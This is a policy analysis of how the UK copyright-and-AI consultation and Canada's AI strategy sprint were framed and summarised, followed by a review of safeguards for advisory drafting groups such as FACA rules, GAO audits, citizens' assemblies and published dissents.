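The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the online figures, and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the emails. Email respondents had not necessarily named an option, so officials had to work out which one they preferred.

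Counting the emails, which made up only 12% of the replies, cut support for option 1 by seven percentage points. If the later percentages are shares of all replies, officials must have counted only about three in ten emails as support for option 1 and about three in ten as support for option 0. But DSIT had written in December that the emails generally reflected the same sentiments as the online replies.

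Both accounts can be true because the two options overlap. Many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law but wanted help enforcing it, above all a duty on developers to disclose their training material. An email asking for that could reasonably count as support for either option.

The overlap arose because officials designed options 1 to 3 as packages that could include measures on transparency, technical tools and licensing as well as changes to the law, whereas option 0 changed nothing. Someone who wanted to keep the existing law and add a duty of disclosure therefore had to choose the option labelled "strengthen copyright". The 88% is strong evidence that these respondents rejected option 3, but much weaker evidence that they wanted stricter copyright law. Few of them asked the government to narrow the existing exceptions.

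### Who replied

Most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, including many individual writers, artists and performers. More than 3,000 responses, just under a third according to DSIT, followed templates that organisations had circulated. One template included a warning that option 3 would fall hardest on small creators, who were the least likely to opt out.

The templates don't explain the result. Even if a third of all replies had followed a template and all of those had backed option 1, about 71% of the remaining replies would still have backed it. Such a calculation can't remove the campaign's wider effect, because the campaign also prompted people to write in their own words. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the British public thinks.

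Most creative organisations and individuals wanted licences in all cases, while most technology respondents wanted option 2 or 3. DSIT did not publish percentages for each sector, though these would have been more useful than the overall figure.

Technology firms did not unite behind the government's proposal either. Google supported a modified version of option 3 with a separate exception for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British companies, wanted the broader option 2. The trade association techUK said some members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" for competing with the EU and other countries.

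Officials had presented option 3 as a balance between AI developers and the creative industries, but each side expected it to favour the other. Several developers of large models thought that companies could find ways to make opting out easy, and that so many rightsholders would then opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. Sony Music and others in the creative industries feared that opting out would not work in practice, which would make option 3 the same as option 2. The dispute was therefore about how many works rightsholders would withhold, and the government concluded that it could not forecast this.

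### How the government dropped its preference

High-profile rightsholders ran a "well-coordinated campaign", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). They could also use the Data (Use and Access) Bill, to which the House of Lords tried to add transparency duties for AI developers. The attempt failed, but to get the bill passed, the government promised a report and an economic impact assessment within nine months, according to Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026). Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* traces the parliamentary fight to the government's stated preference.

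Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that sources close to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed in May 2025 that the government no longer had a preferred option. DSIT published its first percentages seven months later, so they can't have caused the public pressure. Ministers may have seen early tallies, but the order of events suggests that the campaign and the Lords did more than the count of replies to end the preference.

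According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, later told a Lords committee that stating a preference had been a "mistake", and Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, spoke of a "genuine reset moment". On 18 March 2026 Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as The Media Leader reported in *Publishers welcome government walk back on opt-out copyright exception for AI companies*.

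The government did not replace it with the option respondents favoured most. In the report published the same day, it declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, because their developers might withdraw them from the UK. It also set aside option 2 and promised to gather more evidence. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources, but the government offered to develop best practice with industry and to keep monitoring other countries' rules. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* states that the government confirmed in May that it had no current plans to amend copyright law.

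The result so far is option 0, the fallback, which at most a tenth of respondents had chosen. The consultation asked people for only one preferred option, so it did not record their second choices. But comments from supporters of option 1 suggest that many preferred the existing law to an opt-out system. A majority may therefore have found the outcome tolerable, though they had not asked for it.

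The four options remained in use after the government dropped its preference for one of them. Parliament required the impact assessment and the report to cover each option in the consultation, and allowed but did not require them to cover others. Officials had drawn up the list for a ten-week exercise, and about six months after it opened, the government had a legal duty to cover every option on that list.

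But the discussion went somewhat beyond the four listed options. The government's report also examines a "focused exception" for uses such as scientific research or detecting harmful content online, which the government describes as the most popular alternative that respondents suggested. Some had raised it in reply to separate questions about research and about whether the rules should depend on a model's purpose. Those questions probably mattered, because few voters in Pew's experiment went beyond a list when they could. The government did not report how many people proposed the idea.

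The majority and the government agreed on one smaller issue. UK law gives copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. Most respondents to the question on this protection wanted to end it, and the government now proposes to do so. The government also wrote that it had no evidence that the protection was still valuable, so the responses were probably not its only reason.

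Smaller groups have since taken over much of the work. In late 2025, DSIT set up four technical working groups on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creative workers. Their more than 50 members include people from both the creative and technology industries. The government also promised, in a written statement to UK Parliament, a taskforce to propose best practice for labelling AI-generated content. Any new list of options is likely to draw on what these groups produce.

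### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Canada's consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wanted a new national strategy by the end of the year. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), combined an online survey with a task force of 28 experts. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* page shows that officials assigned each member to one of the consultation's themes and asked members to consult their own networks.

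The government called this a "national sprint". The law firm Miller Thomson explains the name as a push to develop Canadian AI quickly and make the country a leader in using it responsibly. The case for speed is reasonable, since a strategy for a fast-changing technology can go out of date while officials are still consulting on it. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist reports that many task force members made a similar argument about Canada as a whole, warning that countries that hesitate end up regulating what others have built.

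The survey had 26 questions under eight themes, all printed in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary of the replies. Ten questions concerned adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian companies, and three concerned safety and public trust. One was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Canadians know the phrase "own the podium" from the country's Olympic funding programme. Another was "how can government and industry work together to accelerate responsible uptake?"

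Both questions take the goal for granted and ask only about the means. None of the 26 questions asks whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly or keep it out of some uses. The word "environment" appears once, in a question about the business environment. Critics could still raise concerns under a question about which regulations Canada needed and another that mentioned AI's "limitations and biases". Respondents could also reject a question's premise in their own words, which a tick-box doesn't allow.

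In an open letter dated 6 November, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), 41 organisations and 123 individuals refused to take part in the consultation. They objected to the survey's "leading language" and "predetermined framing", and to a task force without human rights or civil liberties representatives. They called the consultation an attempt to claim public support for decisions that officials had already made. They wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey. The government had also appointed no Black members to the task force, and it added a law student after Black scholars protested.

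One signatory, the digital rights group OpenMedia, skipped the survey's "biased questions" and sent in findings from its own survey, according to its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*. Critics also set up a rival exercise, the People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions until 15 March 2026. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) presented it as a response to the government's failure to consult meaningfully.

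Critics who boycott a slanted survey avoid lending it legitimacy, but they also keep their own views out of the data. With about 11,300 participants, the absence of the boycott's 164 signatories would hardly change any count. It could matter more for the quality of the evidence, because civil liberties groups would have written some of the more detailed answers on surveillance and discrimination.

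The case for limiting the consultation to 30 days depended on a deadline that the government missed by five months. ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, the day the signatories had wanted the consultation to close, and the strategy followed on 4 June. If the consultation had stayed open until February and the analysis had again taken three months, officials would have had about a month to finish the strategy by the same date, which would have been tight.

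### A summary without numbers

More than 11,300 people and organisations gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% replied as individuals. Only 1,860 participants named the sector they worked in. Of those, 35% were in information technology and 15% in the arts.

ISED used a commercial survey tool and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to clean the answers and sort them into themes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and the summary's text comes partly from the models' output. ISED described the method as "unbiased" and months faster than traditional ones. Its main evidence is a success rate of at least 90% in assigning answers to categories, which would allow about 6,000 errors on 64,600 answers. Random errors would do little harm, but a tendency to misfile unusual opinions would do much more. Outside experts had suggested a way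 to refine the search for minority views, but ISED did not publish separate error rates for those views.

Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the task force, and Cohere supplied one of the models that processed the members' reports. Nothing suggests that this affected the summary, but a government would normally explain such a connection.

In the UK, about 80 officials read every response without using AI. DSIT published the first percentages almost ten months after the consultation closed, while Canada published its summary after three. But the British percentages came from a multiple-choice question, and a computer can count the answers to one in seconds. Canada's summary has no comparable figures because ISED asked only open questions and chose not to publish how many answers the models had put in each category.

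Respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, and concerns about generative AI were "widespread", but neither phrase comes with a number, so readers can't tell a common view from a rare one. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that ISED had disclosed neither its prompts nor how it defined success. It added that the takeaways echoed much of what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had already advocated.

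BetaKit later searched the raw answers for lists of related words. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports language about economic growth in 35.6% of entries, ethical harms in 34.6%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. The article also gives figures of 35% and 32% for the first two themes, which are still close.

These counts fill a gap that the official summary left, but they measure vocabulary and not opinion.

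- *Meaning.* "Privacy" and "ethical" were on the list for harms, so a company boasting of its ethical AI would count as expressing concern. So would someone who thought privacy fears were exaggerated.
- *The questions' own words.* Respondents tend to repeat the terms in a question. "Industry", "investment" and "talent" were among the most frequent word families in the answers, and all three were in the questions.
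- *Ambiguous words.* If BetaKit counted "environment" on its own, some of the 27% concerned the business environment.
- *Length of lists.* A theme with more keywords will usually match more entries, so a different list could reverse a one-point gap.
- *Unit of counting.* BetaKit does not make clear whether an entry is one answer or everything that a person wrote. Its description of the method also doesn't mention answers in French, which English keywords would mostly miss.

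The figure for environmental harms is still informative, even if the true number is well below 27%, because the survey didn't ask about energy, water or climate and respondents raised them on their own. A poll would be a better guide to how common such worries are among Canadians. In 2025 Abacus Data found that 61% believed AI posed a threat to things such as jobs and privacy, according to BetaKit.

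### What the summary softened

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa notes that calls for regulation become less prominent over the course of the consultation summary. In the safety section, respondents demand "strict regulation" of generative AI and penalties for companies that don't comply. The conclusion describes a "general consensus" on transparency and accountability, to be supported by certification standards, audits and education. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway.

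Scassa overstates the contrast a little. The conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, in a sentence on security, and the list of key themes at the front includes risk-based regulation. But the conclusion omits the penalties and the particular hostility to generative AI, and many ministers read only the beginning and end of such documents.

Geist made a similar complaint about the task force. Its members wrote 32 reports, and Geist found that the official summary presented their blunt disagreements as balanced priorities. Some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. Some thought grants had shielded companies from having to find customers, and preferred government purchasing.

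Geist's comparison has its own weakness, because he did not compare the summary with a human reading of the reports. He asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the reports' main themes and areas of disagreement, and a model told to look for disagreement will usually find some. But human readers reached much the same view. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser, looked through some of the reports and found that the experts often agreed on the diagnosis but not on the remedies. BetaKit, whose staff read all of them, described nearly 350 pages of recommendations as a "fractured but urgent road map".

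Close to 300 people and organisations sent in letters or papers that did not follow the survey's questions, so they were the respondents least bound by the eight themes. ISED summarised the submissions from businesses, government bodies and non-government organisations, but not those from academics and private individuals.

Outsiders could check all this because ISED released the underlying material. Geist wrote that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the public's answers, whereas Scassa wrote that it had posted both. The catalogue record for the dataset (ISED, 2026) supports Scassa, since it gives a publication date of 2 February 2026, the same day as the summary. Scassa argues that releasing this material should become standard practice. Geist's and BetaKit's criticisms show why, because when a summary has no numbers, readers can only find out what was left out by checking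 the raw data.

### From eight themes to "AI for All"

Canada published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. Legal 500 lists its six pillars and five priority sectors, which include health and agriculture. The table matches the consultation's themes with the pillars whose titles are closest.

| Consultation theme, in order | Questions | Closest pillar in *AI for All* |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | None by title |
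| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | 3. Powering prosperity |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 5. Scaling Canadian AI |
| Scaling champions and attracting investment | 4 | 5. Scaling Canadian AI |
| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | 1. Protecting Canadians and democracy |
| Education and skills | 3 | 2. Empowering Canadians |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 4. Sovereign AI infrastructure |
| Security | 3 | 1. Protecting Canadians and democracy |
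| Not a theme | 0 | 6. International partnerships |

Most of the themes remained, but trust and safety moved from fifth place to first. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises modern privacy and online safety laws under the first pillar. This is a noticeable change from Solomon's earlier statement that Canada would move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm.

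The respondents may deserve some credit for safety moving up the list of pillars, since the summary recorded their concern about trust and regulation under most of the themes. But two events before June could also have moved it up, even without the consultation. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, and Solomon pressed the company for stronger safety measures. Solomon also met Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model that the company had restricted because of its ability to find security flaws. The order of pillars is also easy to change. Darpan's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), a Canadian Press report, describes the strategy as stressing education and business adoption, with few timelines and details.

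The task force's influence is just as hard to isolate. The strategy commits the federal government to acting as an anchor customer for Canadian AI firms, buying early and in quantity so that they can grow. Several task force reports had recommended this. But Solomon and Carney were already promoting better access to government contracts before the task force met, and public respondents and businesses asked for it too, so the texts can't show whose advice led to the commitment.

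### Which parts of each frame held

In the UK, the framing set by the consultation's questions and options only partly broke down. The government dropped its preferred option but kept its remit. In March 2026 it was still looking for a reform that would reward rightsholders and give developers access to high-quality content, although it acknowledged there was no consensus on how to do both. The status quo also kept its advantage, because the government needed agreement to change the law but not to leave it alone.

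The questions in Canada's consultation limited responses less than critics had feared. Open questions let thousands of people write about harms that the survey did not cover, and their answers are in the public dataset. But officials returned to the original framing in their summary, sorting those answers into the eight themes without saying how common they were. The strategy also kept to the remit, as it is still mainly a plan for wider use of AI and a larger Canadian industry.

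What opponents could do outside the consultations probably explains the difference in outcomes better than the survey designs do. British rightsholders had a clear target in option 3, well-known artists to speak for them, and a bill the government wanted to pass. Canadian critics objected to the general direction of 26 questions, and their government could publish a strategy without a vote in Parliament. The critics could set up their own consultation but could not block the official one.

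The UK and Canadian consultations differ in too many ways to show how much the wording affected responses. Neither government ran a split-sample test, such as telling only half of the respondents which option it preferred. In the UK, announcing the preference clearly failed to win people over and may have drawn more opponents than a neutral paper would have. The Canadian questions may have had more effect on people who gave short answers and had no campaign behind them, but nobody has compared their answers with replies to a differently worded survey.

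ISED has since opened a separate consultation on AI transparency. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* refers back to the October exercise and invites views on any other related issue, which the 26 questions had not done.

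## Safeguards for the group that frames the consultation

British and Canadian officials wrote their own consultation questions and then summarized the answers, with few outside rules to constrain them. Governments do have rules that could restrain a steering group, covering who belongs to it, what interests members declare, who sets its remit and what the parent body must do with a draft. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules for the parent body, and the evidence that they work is limited. It comes mainly from some audits of American advisory committees, a few natural experiments, and close observation of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public study a policy question and recommend an answer.

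### Balance in the drafting group

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires voting committees to be fairly balanced, but the requirement usually doesn't cover the subcommittees that draft for them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies govern the use of subcommittees?* (2017) lets agencies extend the rule to subcommittees, but it is hard to tell how many do. Agencies don't have to report their subcommittees' meetings, membership or costs to the government's database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2015).

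The best evidence for balancing the drafting group comes from laboratory experiments. In Plott and Merlob's experiment, students missed out on the option they would have chosen together because of how the researchers had divided them into subcommittees, so a representative full committee did not make up for a slanted subcommittee. In Druckman and Nelson's study, discussion removed framing effects only when group members had read competing versions. Both studies used artificial tasks, but they suggest that balance matters most at the drafting stage, where FACA doesn't require it.

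Industry has made the same complaint. In 1993 a team of scientists drew up options for President Clinton on logging in the Pacific Northwest forests where the threatened northern spotted owl lives. A forestry association protested that the team had "skewed the range of options considered" by leaving out other opinions. In March 1994 a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the law but refused to block the plan, much as another court later did with the Climate Working Group's report. An industry executive said there would be plenty of time to show that a lawful process would have reached a different result. Both statements appear in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1996), a note in the Ohio State Journal on Dispute Resolution.

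Five seats are too few to represent every interest, and even a full committee becomes hard to manage above about 25 members. The 1996 note describes a way around this, in which organisations with a common interest form a pool and choose their own representative. Pooling also gives the agency less say over who is chosen. Business groups have objected that balance rules fill seats with people who know less about the industry, and some have proposed a cap on the share of public-interest members. A cap would remove the people most likely to question an industry expert, though a drafting group needs someone who understands the technology.

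### Who counts as what

Balance rules also lead to disputes over how members are classified. Members appointed as experts must undergo a conflict-of-interest review, but those appointed as representatives do not have to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed nine agencies for *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). Three of them, the departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture, had appointed most or all members as representatives, even where they wanted independent expertise.

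Four years later, the GAO official Robin Nazzaro testified to Congress in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) that the Office of Government Ethics had clarified its guidance, but the share of members appointed as representatives had fallen only from just over 17% in 2005 to about 16% in 2007. One agency had recorded that every representative on some committees spoke for the committee itself. Others had members representing "academia" or a field of expertise.

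The objection has some merit, but the labels were open to abuse anyway, because they determine who gets an ethics review. It would help if agencies had to record why they chose each person and whom that person represents. Critics could then dispute a stated reason, as they did when a judge compared the vaccine committee's appointments with its balance plan. GAO found in 2004 that only the EPA consistently collected information on candidates' points of view and used it to balance its committees.

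Written procedures work only if officials follow them. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) describes an appointment process in which the EPA solicits nominations, evaluates candidates and obtains approvals. In the 2018 fiscal year, the agency appointed 20 people to two important science committees without the documents in which staff explain whom they propose and why. GAO could identify the omission only because the EPA had a written process.

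### Disclosure of interests

Expert members of American committees file a confidential form that lists their sources of income and assets but not the amounts. They must normally stay out of matters that affect their finances, but an exemption covers interests that come from their ordinary job, as long as the matter affects their employer only as one of a class. An AI company's employee could therefore usually advise on a rule that applies to every developer, though the exemption does not cover shares the employee owns.

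These rules are good at identifying an adviser who might profit from a particular contract. They are much worse at detecting capture by an interest that a whole industry shares. Publishing the information would help outsiders more than filing it in confidence. Pham-Kanter's finding about FDA panellists depended on knowing whether a member had ties to one company or to several. But there is little evidence that disclosure changes the advice.

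Consultants and secretariats are a bigger gap, because people who sort submissions or write a committee's first draft are not members, so the members' ethics rules don't apply to them. The European Commission's tender for help with the AI Code barred conflicting interests, but there was still a complaint about the firms the Commission hired. It would take little effort to publish a list of who drafted each document, who employs them and who paid for the work. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly held in 2020, disclosed that its funders were the House of Commons and two charitable foundations, one of which was the European Climate Foundation. That doesn't show that the foundation influenced anything, but readers could take it into account.

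Disclosure makes work for the people who fill in the forms. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, wants the government to reduce the burden of appointing expert members so that they keep volunteering. The paperwork could make a committee less balanced if it deters unpaid academics more than company employees, whose legal departments can help.

### Deliberation by the full body

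In a later report, also called *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020), GAO checked something close to the rule that a parent committee may not "rubber-stamp" a subcommittee's advice. It reviewed 25 open meetings held by eleven committees and found that members deliberated and decided on their advice in public in 21 of them.

Two committees that advise the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, held the other four meetings. Their members had settled their recommendations in closed working sessions during the year and published them in an annual report, which they only summarised at the public meeting. IRS officials said the closed sessions were "preparatory work", which GSA's regulations let committees do in private. GAO disagreed, because preparatory work covers gathering information, research, analysis and drafting position papers, but not deciding what to recommend. The committees'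 own orientation books also forbade giving substantive advice in closed sessions.

GAO chose these committees partly for their size and activity, so the result doesn't show how often this happens among the nearly 960 committees. GAO also didn't find that IRS officials had dictated the advice. Officials told GAO that they asked clarifying questions in the sessions but did not comment on the recommendations. The public can't check that account because the sessions were closed.

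The audit also found that three of the eleven committees had not produced minutes. The Census Bureau relied on video and the IRS on transcripts, saying these were more complete. GAO pointed out that a transcript can run to more than 100 pages and a recording to several hours. Complete records are useful to researchers, but a member of the public who wants to know what changed in a draft would do better with two pages of decent minutes.

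The duty to deliberate would mean more if the full body received the draft well before the meeting, along with at least one option the drafters had rejected. When NAIAC's members questioned the Law Enforcement Subcommittee's plan for the AI inventories, they had no second text to vote on. Writing up a rejected option would take the drafters perhaps a day or two. It would give the full body an alternative to the draft other than the status quo, which the median member in Romer and Rosenthal's model lacks.

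### The Administrative Conference and the bills in Congress

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, studied FACA in 2011. A draft report that September, by its staff lawyer Reeve Bull, recommended that Congress abolish the exemption for subcommittees and close two other gaps, for committees set up by contractors and for participants without a vote. Some agency representatives said they needed the subcommittee exemption to prepare for meetings. Others at the Conference's workshop saw a "potential for abuse".

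The Conference's Committee on Collaborative Governance weakened the proposal before the full Assembly voted on it. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Public comment regarding ACUS recommendations on federal advisory committees*, the committee dropped the recommendations on contractors and non-voting participants. The revised proposal also said that Congress should not end the exemption for subcommittees unless it wrote an exemption for preparatory work into the law. The campaigners thought the committee might not have found enough recent abuses to justify more.

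The Conference released eleven recommendations on 9 December 2011. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees: An Introduction and Overview* (2016) includes inviting public comment on possible members, setting clear ethics requirements, publishing conflict-of-interest waivers, posting documents online before meetings, providing affordable webcasts and lifting the cap on how many committees agencies may create. It does not mention subcommittees.

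The proposed compromise would have changed less than it seems. Because preparatory work includes drafting, a subcommittee could have kept writing its papers in private even after losing its exemption. It would have had to open any meeting that went beyond preparatory work, and presumably to meet the balance requirement too.

Representative Lacy Clay of Missouri introduced a bill to reform the Federal Advisory Committee Act in every Congress for a decade. The version in the Congressional Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 2019* (2019) would have applied the Act to "any subcommittee or subgroup", though a subcommittee reporting to a parent committee would not have needed its own charter. Agencies would also have had to publish who nominated each member, why they were appointed and any recusals. In the debate, Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia,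 said that agencies often avoided the Act by working through subcommittees, but neither she nor Clay named an agency that had done so.

The House passed the bill that day, as it had passed earlier versions, but none became law. A successor, summarised in the CBO's *H.R. 1930, Federal Advisory Committee Transparency Act* (2022), would also have extended the Act to more committees, but it failed too. The U.S. Senate's narrower *Federal Advisory Committee Database Act* (2025) would require GSA to publish each committee's members, their ethics status and its recommendations. But it expressly excludes subcommittees from the requirement to report how often a committee meets.

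Supporters of the exemption can say that nobody has documented much abuse, and opponents can reply that agencies don't have to report the information that would reveal it. Requiring agencies to list every subcommittee, its members and its meetings would be much less burdensome than opening all the meetings, and would help settle the argument.

### Who may change the remit

The US government once treated official control of the agenda as a safeguard. In the 1940s and 1950s, industries were forming committees to advise the departments that dealt with them. The Justice Department responded in 1955 with guidelines that required the government to set a committee's agenda and a full-time official to chair its meetings. President Kennedy reinforced them by executive order in 1962. Giving officials control of the agenda makes sense if the fear is that industry will choose the questions.

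The Climate Working Group shows the opposite danger, since officials chose its questions to suit a decision they already wanted. A published remit that the full body can amend guards against both dangers. Officials propose the remit, and members can widen it by a recorded vote. This arrangement is uncommon because a government that pays for advice usually wants it on its own question. Sweden publishes its directives, but only the government can change them. A committee that could freely rewrite its remit might also never finish its work.

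Since 2019, under the Ostbelgien Model in Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen topics for separate citizens' assemblies, which then work out the recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists recommends the model as a precedent. The federation quotes the political theorist Naomi Scheinerman, who argues that citizens would pose questions closer to the public's interests than companies and other stakeholder groups would. The community has fewer than 100,000 people, though, and its parliament agreed to the system in advance, neither of which is true of a national AI strategy.

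### What members of citizens' assemblies could change

Researchers have observed steering groups most closely in citizens' assemblies, where they have been able to sit in the room. Assemblies are also a hard test of the safeguards, because members usually start with little knowledge of the subject and depend on the organisers for nearly everything they read.

| | British Columbia, 2004 | French climate convention, 2019–2020 | Climate Assembly UK, 2020 |
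|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 150 | 108 |
| Who framed the work | A chair and a staff that included political scientists | A governance committee | Expert leads, with advisory and academic panels |
| Members could | Choose an electoral system and design its details | Choose measures and ask for a referendum on some | Vote on options and add recommendations |
| Members could not | Go beyond how votes become seats | Change the emissions target | Change the 2050 target |

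The French convention had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Its governance committee planned the sessions and chose most of the speakers. The committee's co-chairs were Laurence Tubiana, a diplomat who had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement, and Thierry Pech, the head of a think tank. The other members included climate specialists, experts on public participation, people from unions and business, and ministry representatives. Two of the 150 citizens, chosen by lot, joined the committee for each session. Three outside guarantors watched over its independence.

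Two seats let the citizens see how the committee planned their work, but probably gave them little control over it. The citizen members changed from session to session, while the other members stayed and knew the committee's earlier decisions. Longer terms would have given the citizens time to learn to handle an agenda better, as Eckel and Holt's volunteers did.

The convention as a whole had more power. The committee tried a small cross-cutting group, nicknamed the squad, for subjects such as finance, but soon abandoned it amid complaints from members. The citizens largely left the carbon tax alone, though their remit allowed them to consider it, and they rejected a 28-hour working week proposed by one of their own working groups.

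France's Citizens' Convention for Climate adopted 149 proposals. Five thematic groups of about 30 people each drafted them, and the full convention voted mostly on blocks of measures. Most blocks passed by very large majorities, which may reflect real agreement or members' trust in the other groups' work. A block vote doesn't show how much support each measure had. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he turned down three straight away. When the citizens met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

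Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Four expert leads prepared the content. An advisory panel of people from business, farming, unions and environmental groups reviewed the plans for balance, and an academic panel checked the material for accuracy. Involve, a charity that helped run the assembly, defends this kind of arrangement in *Myth*. It says that experts from all sides design the information, all the evidence goes online and members can ask for more. Involve has an interest in the reputation of assemblies, but anyone can check the published evidence.

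The panels could make the information fair within the scope of the question, but they could not change the question. Some climate campaigners thought the 2050 target was much too late, but the assembly could not recommend a different one. Members also split into three groups for subjects such as travel, home energy and food, so about 35 people decided the recommendations on each. Near the end, members could go beyond the organisers' list by writing further recommendations on whatever they liked, and the whole assembly voted on them. An AI advisory committee could do the same in an afternoon.

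The most detailed research on staff influence is about British Columbia's assembly. The government asked the assembly whether to replace the province's electoral system and promised a referendum on the answer. Members spent several weekends learning about electoral systems from the staff, held public hearings, and then compared two alternatives in detail: a mixed system with local representatives and party lists, and the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. They chose the transferable vote by 123 to 31 and recommended it by 146 to 7.

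In *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (2009), Amy Lang asked how far experts had steered a forum's members. In her earlier article *But Is It for Real?* (2007), she concluded that real empowerment depends on the limits the institution imposes and on how members' interests and arguments develop during the process. Staff influence should therefore be greatest at the beginning, when members have no firm views and staff choose what they learn, and weaker once members have reasons of their own.

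British Columbia's result is hard to explain by outside pressure alone, since many public submissions favoured the mixed system. Ontario's assembly considered the same two alternatives in 2007, with a similar teaching programme, and recommended the mixed system by 94 to 8. The two assemblies may have reached different results because their members had different priorities, because their staff led them differently, or because their remits differed. Ontario's members could recommend a larger legislature, and did, which made room for party-list seats without making local districts much bigger. British Columbia's members had to work with the existing 79 seats. If that restriction decided the result, then the remit, which officials wrote before the members were chosen, had more influence than the teaching.

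Experts influence assembly members, especially when time is short, the subject is technical and nobody knows how the organisers chose the experts. All three conditions are common in AI consultations. The assemblies' safeguards seem to work fairly well for the information members receive, but they have done little to loosen the remit, because the governments that commissioned the assemblies kept control of it.

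### Published dissents

European Commission rules let members of its expert groups who vote against an opinion, or abstain, attach their reasons to it, but this right applies only when a group votes. The High-Level Expert Group on AI worked largely by consensus, and one member, Metzinger, explained his objections to its ethics guidelines in a newspaper. If his dissent had been attached to the guidelines, their readers would have seen it, and the other members could have replied in the same document.

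Publishing vote shares is a simpler safeguard. Climate Assembly UK reported that 95% of its members supported offshore wind and 34% supported nuclear power. A summary saying only that members supported a "mix of technologies" would have hidden that gap.

No study seems to have measured whether published dissents change what a government does. The case for them is that they record an option the steering group rejected while people can still argue for it. But a member may threaten to dissent to win a concession, and drafters who want unanimity may respond with vaguer wording. A lone dissenter on a five-person drafting group may also not be invited back.

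### Separate people for the questions and the summary

In Canada, ISED wrote the questions and sorted the replies. People who have framed a question tend to interpret the answers in terms of that question, even when they are trying to be fair. The remedy is to have somebody else summarise the replies. The Scottish Government often hires outside researchers to analyse consultation responses.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the question-writers and an independent team would interpret the same replies differently, although the experiment would be easy. Until somebody does, the case for outside analysts rests on common sense and on examples like Canada's. Outside analysts cost money and may misread technical answers. They also work for the department that hired them and may want another contract, so they need the same disclosure rules as any other consultant. A second team inside the department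 would be cheaper but less independent.

### Does openness move the real discussion elsewhere?

People bargain differently in front of an audience. The 1996 note collects arguments from Philip Harter, a lawyer who promoted negotiated rulemaking, in which interested parties draft a regulation together. A representative who gives something up in public has to explain it to supporters, and a company won't reveal sensitive data that competitors or litigants could use. In the note's example from Virginia, two years of open talks about a highway route had failed. The parties then met privately with mediators and kept the press out. Newspapers sued for access, but the parties reached agreement before the court ruled.

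The best evidence on how openness affects a small group's discussions comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and their measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more. So openness can discourage dissent, though it may still be worthwhile.

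Agencies can also avoid open committees by not creating them. In GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998), seven of 19 agencies said that limits on the number of committees had deterred them from setting any up. Heavy procedural duties differ from numerical limits, but they could plausibly have the same effect.

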